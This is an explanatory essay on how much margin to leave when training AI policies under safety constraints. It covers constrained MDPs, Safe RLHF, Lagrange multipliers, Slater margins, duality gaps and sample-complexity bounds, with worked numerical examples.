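# How much slack safety constraints should leave when AI policies are trained

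## What a safety constraint is, and four meanings of slack

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions. The score is called the reward, and training adjusts the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing the next action, to increase the reward. A safety constraint adds a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and a limit that the average cost must not exceed. A delivery robot might earn reward for each parcel delivered and incur cost for each collision, while a chatbot might earn reward for useful answers and incur cost for harmful ones. Training then looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose average cost stays within the limit.

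Developers rarely know a policy's true cost. They estimate it from a finite number of trials, often using a stand-in for the harm they care about, so a policy that appears to just meet the limit may break it. One remedy is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. It is hard to decide how much stricter to make it, because a stricter limit usually lowers the policy's reward.

### The constrained problem

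The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step the system is in some state and picks an action. It receives a reward and a cost, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use the version in which every episode (one run of the task from start to finish) has a fixed number of steps. Write R(π) for the total reward that policy π earns in an episode on average, C(π) for its total cost on average, and b for the limit. The problem is then:

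maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Both quantities are averages, so the constraint doesn't limit the harm in any particular episode. If an episode has a cost of 1 when it contains something harmful and 0 otherwise, C(π) is the probability of harm, and b = 0.10 allows harm in up to one episode in ten on average.

A developer could also subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward instead of setting a limit. This fixes the exchange rate between harm and usefulness in advance, and the harm rate follows from it. With a limit, the developer chooses the harm rate, and solving the optimisation problem determines the exchange rate, which is called the multiplier.

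Language models fit this framework with little adjustment. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the model as the policy. Each kind of harm has its own cost function and budget.

### How Safe RLHF gave language models this form

The usual way to train a chatbot on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is then trained to score well on the reward model. But a single ranking has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer would be more helpful than a refusal but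 less safe.

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. This raised agreement between annotators to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, from 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Annotators also labeled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and as harmful otherwise. The cost model was trained to give harmful responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

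The original constraint required every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible responses, so the constraint used in training applies to the average instead. It requires the expected cost plus a constant d to be at most zero, or equivalently, the expected cost to be at most −d. The developer picks d. The limit −d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

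The replacement is much weaker than the original. Nine responses that score −1 and one that scores +9 average zero, so mildly harmless responses can offset a badly harmful one. A limit of −3 makes this harder, but still does not correspond to a definite share of harmful responses. In the experiment, annotators marked 53.08% of the starting model's responses on the evaluation set as harmful, and 2.45% of the model's responses after round three. The later rounds also added new preference data and prompts from researchers who had attacked the model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of moving the limit.

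Later work has pressed on the gap between the constraint and what it delivers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF comes with no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose a different training objective, but they too constrain only the average. Enforcing safety on each response, they argue, would mean optimising against the worst possible response, which makes training brittle. (They also find errors in the cost model itself, which no choice of d removes by itself.)

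### Two policies and a limit of 0.10

A small example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot:

- The cautious policy has reward 4, and 5% of its responses are harmful.
- The free policy has reward 10, and 30% of its responses are harmful.

The limit is a harmful-response rate of 0.10. The free policy exceeds it, while the cautious policy meets it but earns much less reward. These are the only two policies, but the developer can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each conversation and using it throughout.

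If the free policy handles a fraction p of the conversations, the harm rate is 0.05 + 0.25p and the reward is 4 + 6p. The harm rate reaches 0.10 at p = 0.2, so the best mixture uses the free policy 20% of the time and has a reward of 5.2.

Mixing in this sense is a normal tool in the theory. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses an algorithm that chooses at random, in each episode, between a policy already known to be safe and a candidate it is still learning about. Mixing requires keeping both policies available. Averaging the parameters of two large models into one is a different operation, which Pandit and colleagues rule out as impractical.

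### Why training ends on the boundary

The best mixture has a harm rate of exactly 0.10, which is the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, if some policy meets the limit but no policy with the highest unconstrained reward does, then every best policy within the limit uses the whole cost budget.

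To prove this, suppose the best policy within the limit has a cost below it. The best unconstrained policy has a higher reward, but its cost exceeds the limit. Mixing a small enough share of it into the first policy raises the reward while keeping the cost within the limit, so the first policy was not the best one within the limit.

In the example, the mixture that uses the free policy 12% of the time has a reward of 4.72 and a harm rate of 0.08, which is 0.02 below the limit. Sending every conversation to the free policy would raise the harm rate by 0.22, so the developer can divert one conversation in eleven to it without exceeding the limit. This raises the harm rate to 0.10 and returns the reward to 5.2.

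*Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how, when the limit binds, an optimal policy is typically deterministic in every state except one, where it randomises between two actions. The probabilities of those two actions are set so that the cost equals the limit.

Practical training methods have a similar effect. Many put a weight on the cost and adjust it during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this weight as a learned price, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely conservative. Safe RLHF works this way. In their third round, Dai and colleagues found that, with the model already safe enough, training tended to maintain harmlessness rather than optimise it further.

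There are exceptions. If the best unconstrained policy is already safe enough, the limit has no effect, and the policy may sit well inside it. The theorem covers the set of all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and Fan and colleagues note that the best network need not lie on the boundary. Real training runs may also stop short of the limit. Fan and colleagues report that standard gradient methods often settle inside it, which they regard as a waste, and their own method deliberately moves the policy toward the limit when it is safer than it needs to be.

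Training may leave some room below the limit by chance, but a developer who wants dependable room has to build it in. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, methods with an adjustable penalty for unsafe behavior tended to oscillate around the limit during training, so whether a run ends above or below the limit depends partly on when the developer stops it.

### Four quantities called slack

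Papers on constrained training use "slack", or a similar term, for at least four different things. Some of these mean extra safety, and one means permitted violation of the constraint.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater margin (ζ) | limit minus the lowest cost any policy can reach | 0.05 | the problem |
| Training margin (Δ) | true limit minus the limit used in training | 0.02, if training aims at 0.08 | the developer |
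| Realised slack | true limit minus the finished policy's true cost | 0 for the best mixture | the outcome of training |
| Relaxation (u) | amount added to the limit to loosen it | 0.05, if the developer accepts 0.15 | the developer, directly or through a price |

The Slater margin takes its name from Slater's condition, the requirement that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. The margin depends only on the available policies, the measure of cost and the limit, so no training setting can change it. The developer may not know how large it is. Zuo and Stradi distinguish it from the margin of the safe policy the developer starts with, which can be much smaller. Someone who knew only of a policy with a harm rate of 0.08 would have a known margin of 0.02, even though a margin of 0.05 is attainable. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov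 Decision Processes* (2023) uses the word "slack" on its own for this kind of margin.

The training margin is a chosen amount Δ, and training solves the same problem with b − Δ in place of b. Liu and colleagues need it to offset their algorithm's cost estimates, which are deliberately low to encourage exploration. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, call it a safety margin and shrink it as data come in. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) uses the same device under the name "conservative constraints".

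Fan and colleagues mean realised slack when they write of "cost slack" or unused budget. Realised slack depends on the training margin, estimation errors, and how completely the training run solved its problem. It can be negative, in which case the policy violates the limit. A developer can only estimate it, by testing the finished policy.

A relaxation moves the limit the other way, to b + u. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, developed a method for cases where nobody knows beforehand which requirements are realistic. The developer sets a penalty for loosening, and training loosens each limit until the added penalty for loosening it slightly more would equal the gain. Easy limits hardly move, barely achievable ones move noticeably, and impossible ones move far enough to become achievable. They warn that relaxing too much can do as much harm as relaxing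 too little, because the system then solves a problem nobody wanted solved. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) calls u a "slack variable". *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning language models, with a penalty of β times the squared size of the relaxation. As β grows without bound, the relaxation shrinks to zero, which restores the strict problem.

"More slack" can therefore mean a safer model in one of these papers and a less safe model in another. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses "slack" in a further sense, for a chosen constant that absorbs estimation error, and the resulting guarantee still permits a small violation.

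Papers also use different sign conventions. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, constrain a quantity that is good to have, so their constraint is "value ≥ b", and raising b tightens it. Zuo and colleagues do the same. Even accounts of Safe RLHF differ. A larger d is stricter in the original, but Pandit and colleagues use d for the limit itself, so a larger d is looser. From here on, constraints have the form cost ≤ limit, and tightening means lowering the limit.

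### What the choice of margin has to balance

With no training margin, the developer in the example runs the 20% mixture and earns 5.2. If the free policy's true harm rate is 0.35 instead of the estimated 0.30, the mixture's true rate is 0.11, which violates the limit.

A training margin of 0.02 would have prevented this. The developer would have trained to a target of 0.08 and got the 12% mixture, whose true rate, with the same error, is 0.086. The realised slack is 0.014, and the error accounts for the difference from the 0.02 margin. By the developer's figures, the margin lowers reward by 0.48, whether or not the estimate was wrong.

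A larger margin protects against larger errors but gives up more capability. A margin of 0.05 equals the Slater margin and leaves only the cautious policy, which has a reward of 4. A margin of 0.06 would require a policy with a harm rate of 0.04 or less, and none exists.

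## How much reward a tighter limit gives up

The curve V(b) determines how much reward a training margin gives up. V(b) is the highest average reward that any policy, including a mixture of policies, can earn while keeping its average cost within the limit b. In the two-policy example, the curve starts at a limit of 0.05, where the cautious policy earns a reward of 4. It rises in a straight line to a reward of 10 at a limit of 0.30, where the free policy can handle every conversation, and is flat beyond that.

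The line rises by 6 over a width of 0.25, so its slope is 24. This slope is the multiplier λ, the amount of reward gained for each unit the limit loosens or lost for each unit it tightens. A training margin of 0.02 therefore loses 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 reward, as found earlier. One unit of harm rate spans 0% to 100% harmful responses, so it may be easier to think of λ as 0.24 reward per percentage point.

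### Why the price rises as the limit tightens

With only two policies, the developer gives up the same amount of reward for each unit of reduction in the harm rate. Suppose the developer adds a middle policy with reward 6 and a harm rate of 0.10, and the limit is now 0.20.

| Limit | Best mixture | Best reward | Price of tightening further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | half middle, half free | 8 | 20 per unit |
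| 0.15 | three quarters middle, one quarter free | 7 | 20 per unit |
| 0.10 | middle only | 6 | 40 per unit |
| 0.08 | 60% middle, 40% cautious | 5.2 | 40 per unit |
| 0.05 | cautious only | 4 | no safer policy exists |

As the limit tightens from 0.20 to 0.10, the developer moves conversations from the free policy to the middle one. This gives up 4 in reward for every 0.20 of harm removed, or 20 per unit of harm. At 0.10 the free policy is no longer in use, so the developer can only tighten the limit further by moving conversations from the middle policy to the cautious one. This gives up 2 in reward for every 0.05 of harm removed, or 40 per unit.

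As the limit tightens, the developer always starts with the trade that gives up the least reward per unit of harm reduced. If the middle policy had a reward of only 5, the developer would never use it, because mixing the cautious and free policies to reach a harm rate of 0.10 earns 5.2.

For any two limits, a half-and-half mixture of the best policy for each has a cost no higher than the midpoint of the limits, and its reward is the average of the two best rewards. The best reward at the midpoint is therefore at least that average, and the same reasoning holds for other proportions. This makes the curve of best reward against the limit concave, so its slope never falls as the limit tightens.

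Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the same result without needing a coin toss at the start of each episode. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Any blend of two occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of a single policy, so one policy that randomises its actions during the episode can do as well as a coin toss between two policies.

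### Reading the price off the multiplier

Optimisation theory defines the multiplier without reference to the curve. Suppose the developer charges each policy λ per unit of cost above the limit and credits it λ per unit below. Then a λ of zero or more is a multiplier if no policy, safe or unsafe, comes out with more than V(b):

R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) ≤ V(b) for every policy π

In the two-policy example with a limit of 0.10, V(b) is 5.2. With a penalty weight of 24, the cautious policy scores 4 + 24 × 0.05 = 5.2 and the free policy scores 10 − 24 × 0.20 = 5.2. With a weight of 20 the free policy would score 6, and with a weight of 30 the cautious policy would score 5.5. Both scores exceed 5.2, so 24 is the only multiplier.

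At a corner of the curve, many multipliers satisfy the definition. With three policies and a limit of 0.10, every number from 20 to 40 does. Bertsekas, Ozdaglar and Tseng (2004) explain in *Enhanced Fritz John Conditions for Convex Programming* that, outside the exceptional cases described below, the smallest multiplier gives the best rate at which reward can rise as the limit is loosened. A training margin tightens the limit, so the largest multiplier gives the rate at which reward is lost. A developer whose training run settled on 20 would expect a margin of 0.02 to reduce reward by 0.40, but it would actually reduce it by 0.80.

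Even away from corners, the multiplier λ gives the rate at which reward falls only for the first small tightening of the limit. At a limit of 0.20, λ is 20, so multiplying it by a margin of 0.12 gives an estimated loss of 2.4. The true loss is 2.8, because reward falls at 40 per unit over the last part of the tightening. This estimate never overstates the loss, because the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit.

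### Slater's condition and the highest possible price

In symbols, Slater's condition is that C(π) < b for some policy π. (Bertsekas and Koksal (2000), in *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions*, credit it to a work by Slater from 1950.) When it holds, the Slater margin ζ puts a ceiling on the multiplier, and the proof takes two lines. Apply the definition above to the safest policy, whose cost is b − ζ:

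(reward of the safest policy) + λζ ≤ V(b)

λ ≤ (V(b) − reward of the safest policy) / ζ

In the two-policy example with a limit of 0.10, the upper bound on the reward lost per unit of tightening is (5.2 − 4) / 0.05 = 24, which equals the true rate. With three policies and a limit of 0.20, the bound is (8 − 4) / 0.15 ≈ 26.7, while the true rate is 20. The bound is too high here because it averages the loss all the way down to the safest policy, including the stretch where reward falls by 40 per unit.

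The proof works for any policy with some room below the limit, not just the safest one, and a less cautious policy may give a lower ceiling. The middle policy has a margin of 0.10 and a reward of 6, so it gives a ceiling of (8 − 6) / 0.10 = 20, which matches the true value exactly. A developer who has one reasonably safe model can therefore calculate a ceiling without knowing how much safer a model could get.

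When the Slater margin is small, tightening the limit can lose a very large amount of reward per unit of harm removed, but it doesn't always. Suppose the safest policy has reward 4 and a harm rate of 0.095, the middle and free policies are as before, and the limit is 0.10. The Slater margin is then 0.005. Using all of it as a training margin means replacing the middle policy with the safest one, which lowers reward from 6 to 4 to remove half a percentage point of harm, a loss of 400 per unit. Without the middle policy, the Slater margin would still be 0.005, but the loss would be about 29 per unit, because the only trade would be between the safest policy and the free one.

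Mixing also gives an upper bound on the total loss from a training margin Δ. The developer can meet the stricter limit by sending a fraction Δ/ζ of conversations to the safest policy and handling the rest as before. A better way may exist, so the loss is at most Δ/ζ times the difference in reward between the current best policy and the safest one. If Δ is a tenth of the Slater margin ζ, the loss is at most a tenth of that difference. In the three-policy example, with a margin of 0.12, the upper bound is 3.2, the multiplier gives a lower bound of 2.4, and the true loss is 2.8.

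Tightening the limit by Δ during training reduces the Slater margin from ζ to ζ − Δ, which raises the upper bound on the multiplier. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) bounds the sum of the multipliers by 2/φ, where φ is the Slater margin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound without tightening is 1/ζ, and doubling it covers any Δ up to ζ/2.

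### Problems with no multiplier, or no largest one

The ceiling disappears when the Slater margin is zero, and some problems then have no multiplier at all. The standard example is minimizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies the constraint, so the best value is 0. A multiplier λ would have to keep x + λx² at or above 0 for every x. But at x = −1/(2λ) the sum is −1/(4λ), which is negative however large λ is.

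Suppose we minimize x subject to x² ≤ u, starting from u = 0. Loosening the limit to u lets x fall to −√u, a gain of √u. Loosening by 0.01 gains 0.1, which is 10 per unit, and loosening by 0.0001 gains 0.01, which is 100 per unit. The gain per unit keeps rising as the step shrinks, and it is infinite at u = 0. Bertsekas and colleagues prove that this is typical of convex problems that have an optimal solution but no multiplier. If the problem's functions also satisfy a mild continuity condition, there are ever smaller violations whose gain per unit grows without bound.

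A developer could accidentally create this problem by limiting the squared excess harm instead of the harm rate itself. Requiring a harm rate of at most 0.10 allows exactly the same policies as requiring the squared excess over 0.10 to be zero. But loosening the squared limit from zero to u lets the harm rate rise by √u, so in the two-policy example the reward rises by 24√u, and the multiplier of 24 no longer exists. Limiting the average cost itself avoids this problem in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, because V then consists of finitely many straight pieces and the gain from loosening always has a finite rate.

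Even then, the multipliers may have no upper bound. This happens in the two-policy example when the limit is 0.05, the cautious policy's own harm rate. Loosening the limit still gains 24 in reward per unit, so 24 is a multiplier. Every larger number is also a multiplier, because raising it increases the penalty on the free policy while the cautious policy still has none. The range is infinite because no policy is safer than the cautious one, so a tighter limit can't be met however much reward is given up. A training method that raises λ whenever the measured harm rate is above the limit may then keep raising it, since estimation error alone can make the cautious policy look slightly unsafe.

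A constraint qualification is a condition on the constraints that guarantees suitable multipliers exist. Slater's condition is one for convex problems. Two others apply more widely, and both concern the gradients of the constraints that are exactly at their limits. A constraint's gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the constrained quantity fastest.

Linear independence requires that none of these gradients is zero or a combination of the others. Suppose a developer measures harm with two classifiers that always agree, and sets a limit of 0.10 on each. The two gradients are identical, so linear independence fails. The two multipliers still add up to 24, but they could be 24 and 0, or 12 and 12. *Intrinsic formulation of KKT conditions and constraint qualifications on smooth manifolds* (Bergmann and Herzog, 2018) shows that multipliers are generically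 unique exactly when linear independence holds.

The Mangasarian-Fromovitz qualification is weaker. It requires that some small change to the policy simultaneously lower every cost that is at its limit. If there are equality constraints, their gradients must also be linearly independent, and the change must keep those constraints satisfied. The duplicated classifiers meet this condition, since any change that lowers one harm rate lowers the other.

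Now suppose the developer also limits refusals to 21%. The cautious policy refuses 25% of requests and the free policy 5%, so at least 20% of conversations must use the free policy. The harm limit of 0.10 allows at most 20%. Each limit on its own leaves plenty of room, but only one mixture meets both. Any change that lowers one rate raises the other, so the constraint qualification fails. Penalty weights of 24 on harm and 0 on refusals work, and so do 32 on harm and 10 on refusals. Each increase of 1 in the refusal weight requires an increase of 0.8 in the harm weight, and both can grow without bound. A developer with several limits therefore has to look for one policy that meets all of them with room to spare, because having a separate policy well inside each limit isn't enough.

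Gauvin (1977), in *A necessary and sufficient regularity condition to have bounded multipliers*, proved that at a local optimum of a problem with smooth functions, the set of multipliers is non-empty and bounded if and only if the Mangasarian-Fromovitz qualification holds. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (2021) explains that the set is unbounded when the constraints can balance one another with no contribution from the objective, as harm and refusals do at a ratio of 0.8 to 1. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) notes that Gauvin's result also covers non-convex problems, which matters for neural networks. The result establishes only that a bound exists, and putting a number on it takes something like the Slater margin.

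### The duality gap

A training method with an adjustable penalty weight λ uses the score R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) instead of solving the constrained problem directly. For any λ ≥ 0, the highest achievable score is at least V(b), because the best policy within the limit earns reward V(b) and incurs no penalty. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this highest score as low as possible. If that minimum is still above V(b), the difference is the duality gap.

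In the two-policy example with a limit of 0.10, the cautious policy scores 4 + 0.05λ and the free policy scores 10 − 0.20λ. The higher of the two scores is lowest at λ = 24, where both are 5.2. If the developer can mix the policies, the best reward within the limit is also 5.2, so the gap is zero. If the developer cannot mix them, the scores stay the same but the best reward within the limit falls to the cautious policy's 4, so the gap is 1.2.

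A convex problem can still have a duality gap. Bertsekas and colleagues discuss an example by Duffin in which the best value is 1, but loosening the constraint by any amount lets the value get arbitrarily close to 0. The dual value is 0, so the gap is 1. In this example, V jumps at the limit and Slater's condition fails.

Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if Slater's condition holds and the rewards and costs at each step are bounded. This is surprising because average reward is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities. Their proof instead uses V, which is concave by the blending argument, and the zero gap then follows from standard theory.

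A second theorem in the same paper bounds the loss from using a neural network as the policy. Suppose the network can match any policy closely enough that, in every state, its action probabilities differ from the policy's by at most ε in total. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the dual value falls short of the ideal by at most (1 + λ)ε/(1 − γ), where λ is the multiplier (the sum, if there are several) for a limit tightened by ε/(1 − γ). The network's imprecision thus acts like an unintended training margin of ε/(1 − γ), with the same loss of up to λ in reward per unit of margin.

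With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit tightens by 1, where the highest possible total is 100. If λ is 24, the bound allows a loss of 25. If the tightened limit is impossible to meet, λ is infinite and the bound is useless, so a small Slater margin is a problem here too. Paternain and colleagues say that using a network loses almost nothing, which is true if the network is rich enough, but they concede that the networks in common use often aren't. These networks typically output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they can't imitate every policy.

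In the paper's experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses the unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. Solving the inner problem exactly for each penalty weight effectively eliminated the gap. Taking a single gradient step instead reduced it more slowly, and only to near zero. Making the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and at the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

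### A correct price does not pick out a safe policy

Even with a zero duality gap, no fixed penalty weight reliably produces a harm rate of 0.10 in the two-policy example. At the correct weight of 24, the cautious policy, the free policy and every mixture of them score 5.2, so the score doesn't favor the 20% mixture over the free policy, which has a harm rate of 0.30. If the weight is slightly lower, training picks the free policy, and if it is slightly higher, training picks the cautious one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers whether non-convexity explains the limits of fixed reward weights, and rules it out because the duality gap is zero. In this example, the tied scores cause the problem.

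An adjustable penalty weight moves back and forth across the value at which policies tie. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy violates its constraints if the weight reacts too slowly. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) give a severe example from a classification task with several fairness constraints. After accuracy had settled, each constraint but one was violated 30–45% of the time, and at least one was violated in 85% of the iterations shown. The textbook remedy is to save the models from many iterations and pick among them at random, which is rarely practical.

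Elenter and colleagues prove that a rich enough model comes close to the ideal solution in both performance and constraint values, without randomisation. Their bound grows with the multipliers and with the model's approximation error. It also requires a stronger form of Slater's condition and an objective curved enough to have a single best solution at each multiplier value, which excludes ties like the one at 24. Expected reward alone lacks this curvature, but chatbot training usually adds some by penalising or limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Over all possible response distributions, this penalty leaves one best policy for each multiplier value.

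A real model may not be able to reach that policy. For this reason, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) criticises methods that take the ideal distribution as given. Its method damps the oscillation by adjusting both the policy and the multipliers in anticipation of the next step, and the final policy converges to an optimal one when the policy can be any distribution. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead adjusts the multiplier with a controller, borrowed from control engineering, that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulated environments.

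### Limits that are not on the average

The estimates so far of the reward given up are all for limits on average cost, which can hide very bad episodes. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a standard multiplier method had a mean cost of 16.65 per episode during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 51 or more. Tightening the limit on the mean might remove those bad episodes, or it might remove some of the harmless small costs and leave the bad episodes in place, and the multiplier is the same in both cases.

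Some limits must hold in every state, such as a minimum distance from a pedestrian. Each state then needs its own penalty weight, and since there may be infinitely many states, developers train a second network to set them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that using this network amplifies the oscillations, because changing the penalty weight in one state also changes it in others.

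The zero-gap theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities, even if the learner has to discover them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example with a positive gap, in which the limit must hold for the worst case in a range of transition probabilities. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single set of probabilities. The blending argument fails because a policy's occupation measure depends on the environment, so a single policy that reproduces a blend in one environment may not reproduce it in another. A developer who wants a limit to hold despite changes after deployment therefore can't assume that some penalty weight will lead to the best policy.

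### Prices in actual training runs

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured V directly for eight simulated robot tasks. For each task they trained policies at 25 fixed multiplier settings, ten times each, and plotted reward against cost. (They rescaled the training signals so that a setting of 1 weighs reward and cost equally. The price is therefore the slope of the measured curve and not the setting itself.)

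Several curves have roughly the shape that theory predicts. In a task where a robot circles an area, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. In a button-pressing task, the slope hardly changes. The curve for a hopping robot does not fit, because it is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Exact training with a fixed penalty per unit of cost cannot produce this dent, since every exact solution lies on the concave outer edge. The dent must come from imperfect training, the rescaling or the averaging. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing across noisy runs caused a smaller irregularity in the same task.

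The amount of reward given up also varies a great deal between tasks. With a standard adjustable multiplier, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the average reward in a goal-reaching task from 22.83 to 6.62, a loss of about 1 for each unit the limit was lowered. In the circling task, the same change made no clear difference (41.80 before and 42.43 after, with large variation between runs), even though the smoothed curve is steep in that region. I would not trust a slope estimated from a handful of noisy runs to much better than a factor of two.

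Multiplier settings do not carry over between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The policy kept more than 75% of its unpenalised reward at multipliers up to 1 in a grid navigation task, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others.

Trained models may also fall well short of the best possible curve. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) computes the highest reward a language model can reach for a given amount of drift from its starting point, on a safety task and a summarisation task. Three common training methods fell substantially short of that limit, while generating several answers and keeping the best one came close. The paper's curve relates reward to drift rather than harm, but the same kind of shortfall could easily occur with a safety limit. If it did, a developer might regain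 the reward given up to a training margin by training better, a possibility the multiplier does not measure.

Finally, the runs often missed their target limits. In the circling task, the fixed multiplier that Spoor and colleagues had selected for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75. In the goal-reaching task, all three of their methods had average costs above 25, at 25.48, 25.52 and 30.84. Even methods that met a limit on average had individual runs that exceeded it, so Spoor and colleagues asked whether practitioners should train against stricter limits than the ones they need.

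## How much data it takes to meet a limit without violation

The training margin a developer needs depends partly on how accurately they can estimate a policy's cost, which depends on how much data they have. Vaswani and colleagues worked out how many samples it takes to come close to the best reward within a limit, and how many more it takes if the policy may not exceed the limit at all.

### Relaxed and strict guarantees

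Both guarantees use a tolerance ε, which the developer chooses, and compare the policy with V(b), the best reward within the true limit b.

- The relaxed guarantee is a reward of at least V(b) − ε and a cost of at most b + ε.
- The strict guarantee is a reward of at least V(b) − ε and a cost of at most b.

Either guarantee can fail with a small probability, because the data may happen to be unrepresentative. Even the strict guarantee covers only the average cost, not the cost of any particular conversation.

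### The algorithm

Vaswani and colleagues consider a CMDP with S states and A actions. The developer knows the reward and cost of each action in each state, but not the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A simulator can sample a next state for any state and action the developer chooses. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor of γ, the total reward or cost is at most 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The Slater margin ζ, the distance from the limit down to the lowest cost any policy can reach, is on the same scale.

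The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw N next states for every combination of state and action. The observed frequencies give an estimated model of the environment.
2. Change the limit. For the relaxed guarantee, loosen it by 3ε/8. For the strict guarantee, tighten it by a training margin Δ.
3. Starting with a multiplier λ of zero, find the policy with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost in the estimated model.
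4. Raise λ if this policy's estimated cost is above the new limit and lower it if the cost is below. Go back to step 3.
5. After T rounds, return a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout.

The mixture is necessary because a single value of λ may not select a policy that meets the limit, as the two-policy example showed. Only the first step uses data, but the later ones can take a lot of computation. For the strict guarantee, the bound on T grows with 1/ζ⁴, so halving the Slater margin ζ multiplies the number of rounds by 16.

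Step 3 also creates a statistical problem, because it selects policies that look good in the estimated model, and some of them look good only because of errors in that model. The usual error bounds apply only to a policy chosen before seeing the data. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add a tiny random amount to each reward, so that every state has one clearly best action, and round λ to a grid of values. This leaves few enough candidate policies for one error bound to cover them all.

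The developer needs only a rough value of ζ to set Δ. Estimating ζ to within a factor of two takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, consider ζ hard to estimate in practice, but note that any positive lower bound on it is enough. A developer who has one policy with a known margin below the limit can use that margin as the bound, but this requires more data.

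### How many samples each guarantee needs

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples is

relaxed guarantee: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

strict guarantee: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

On this scale, meeting the relaxed guarantee takes no more data than learning a good policy with no limit. Meeting the strict guarantee takes 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times as much. With γ = 0.9, that is 400 times as much data for a Slater margin of 0.5 and 1,600 times as much for a margin of 0.25.

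A Slater margin of 0.5 is only 5% of the highest possible cost of 10, which gives a factor of 1/0.05², or 400. If γ rises to 0.99, the highest possible cost becomes 100. A margin of 0.5 then gives a factor of 40,000, and a margin of 5, again 5% of the maximum, gives 400.

Greater confidence requires comparatively little extra data. Cutting the probability of failure from 5% to 0.1% less than doubles the amount needed, because that amount depends only logarithmically on the probability.

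These formulas are better for comparing problems than for deciding how much data to collect. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the constants in the proof imply more than four million samples for every combination of state and action, even for the relaxed guarantee. The constants also multiply the ratio between the two guarantees' sample requirements by 2,500, from 400 to a million. A good algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice.

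### Where the extra factor comes from

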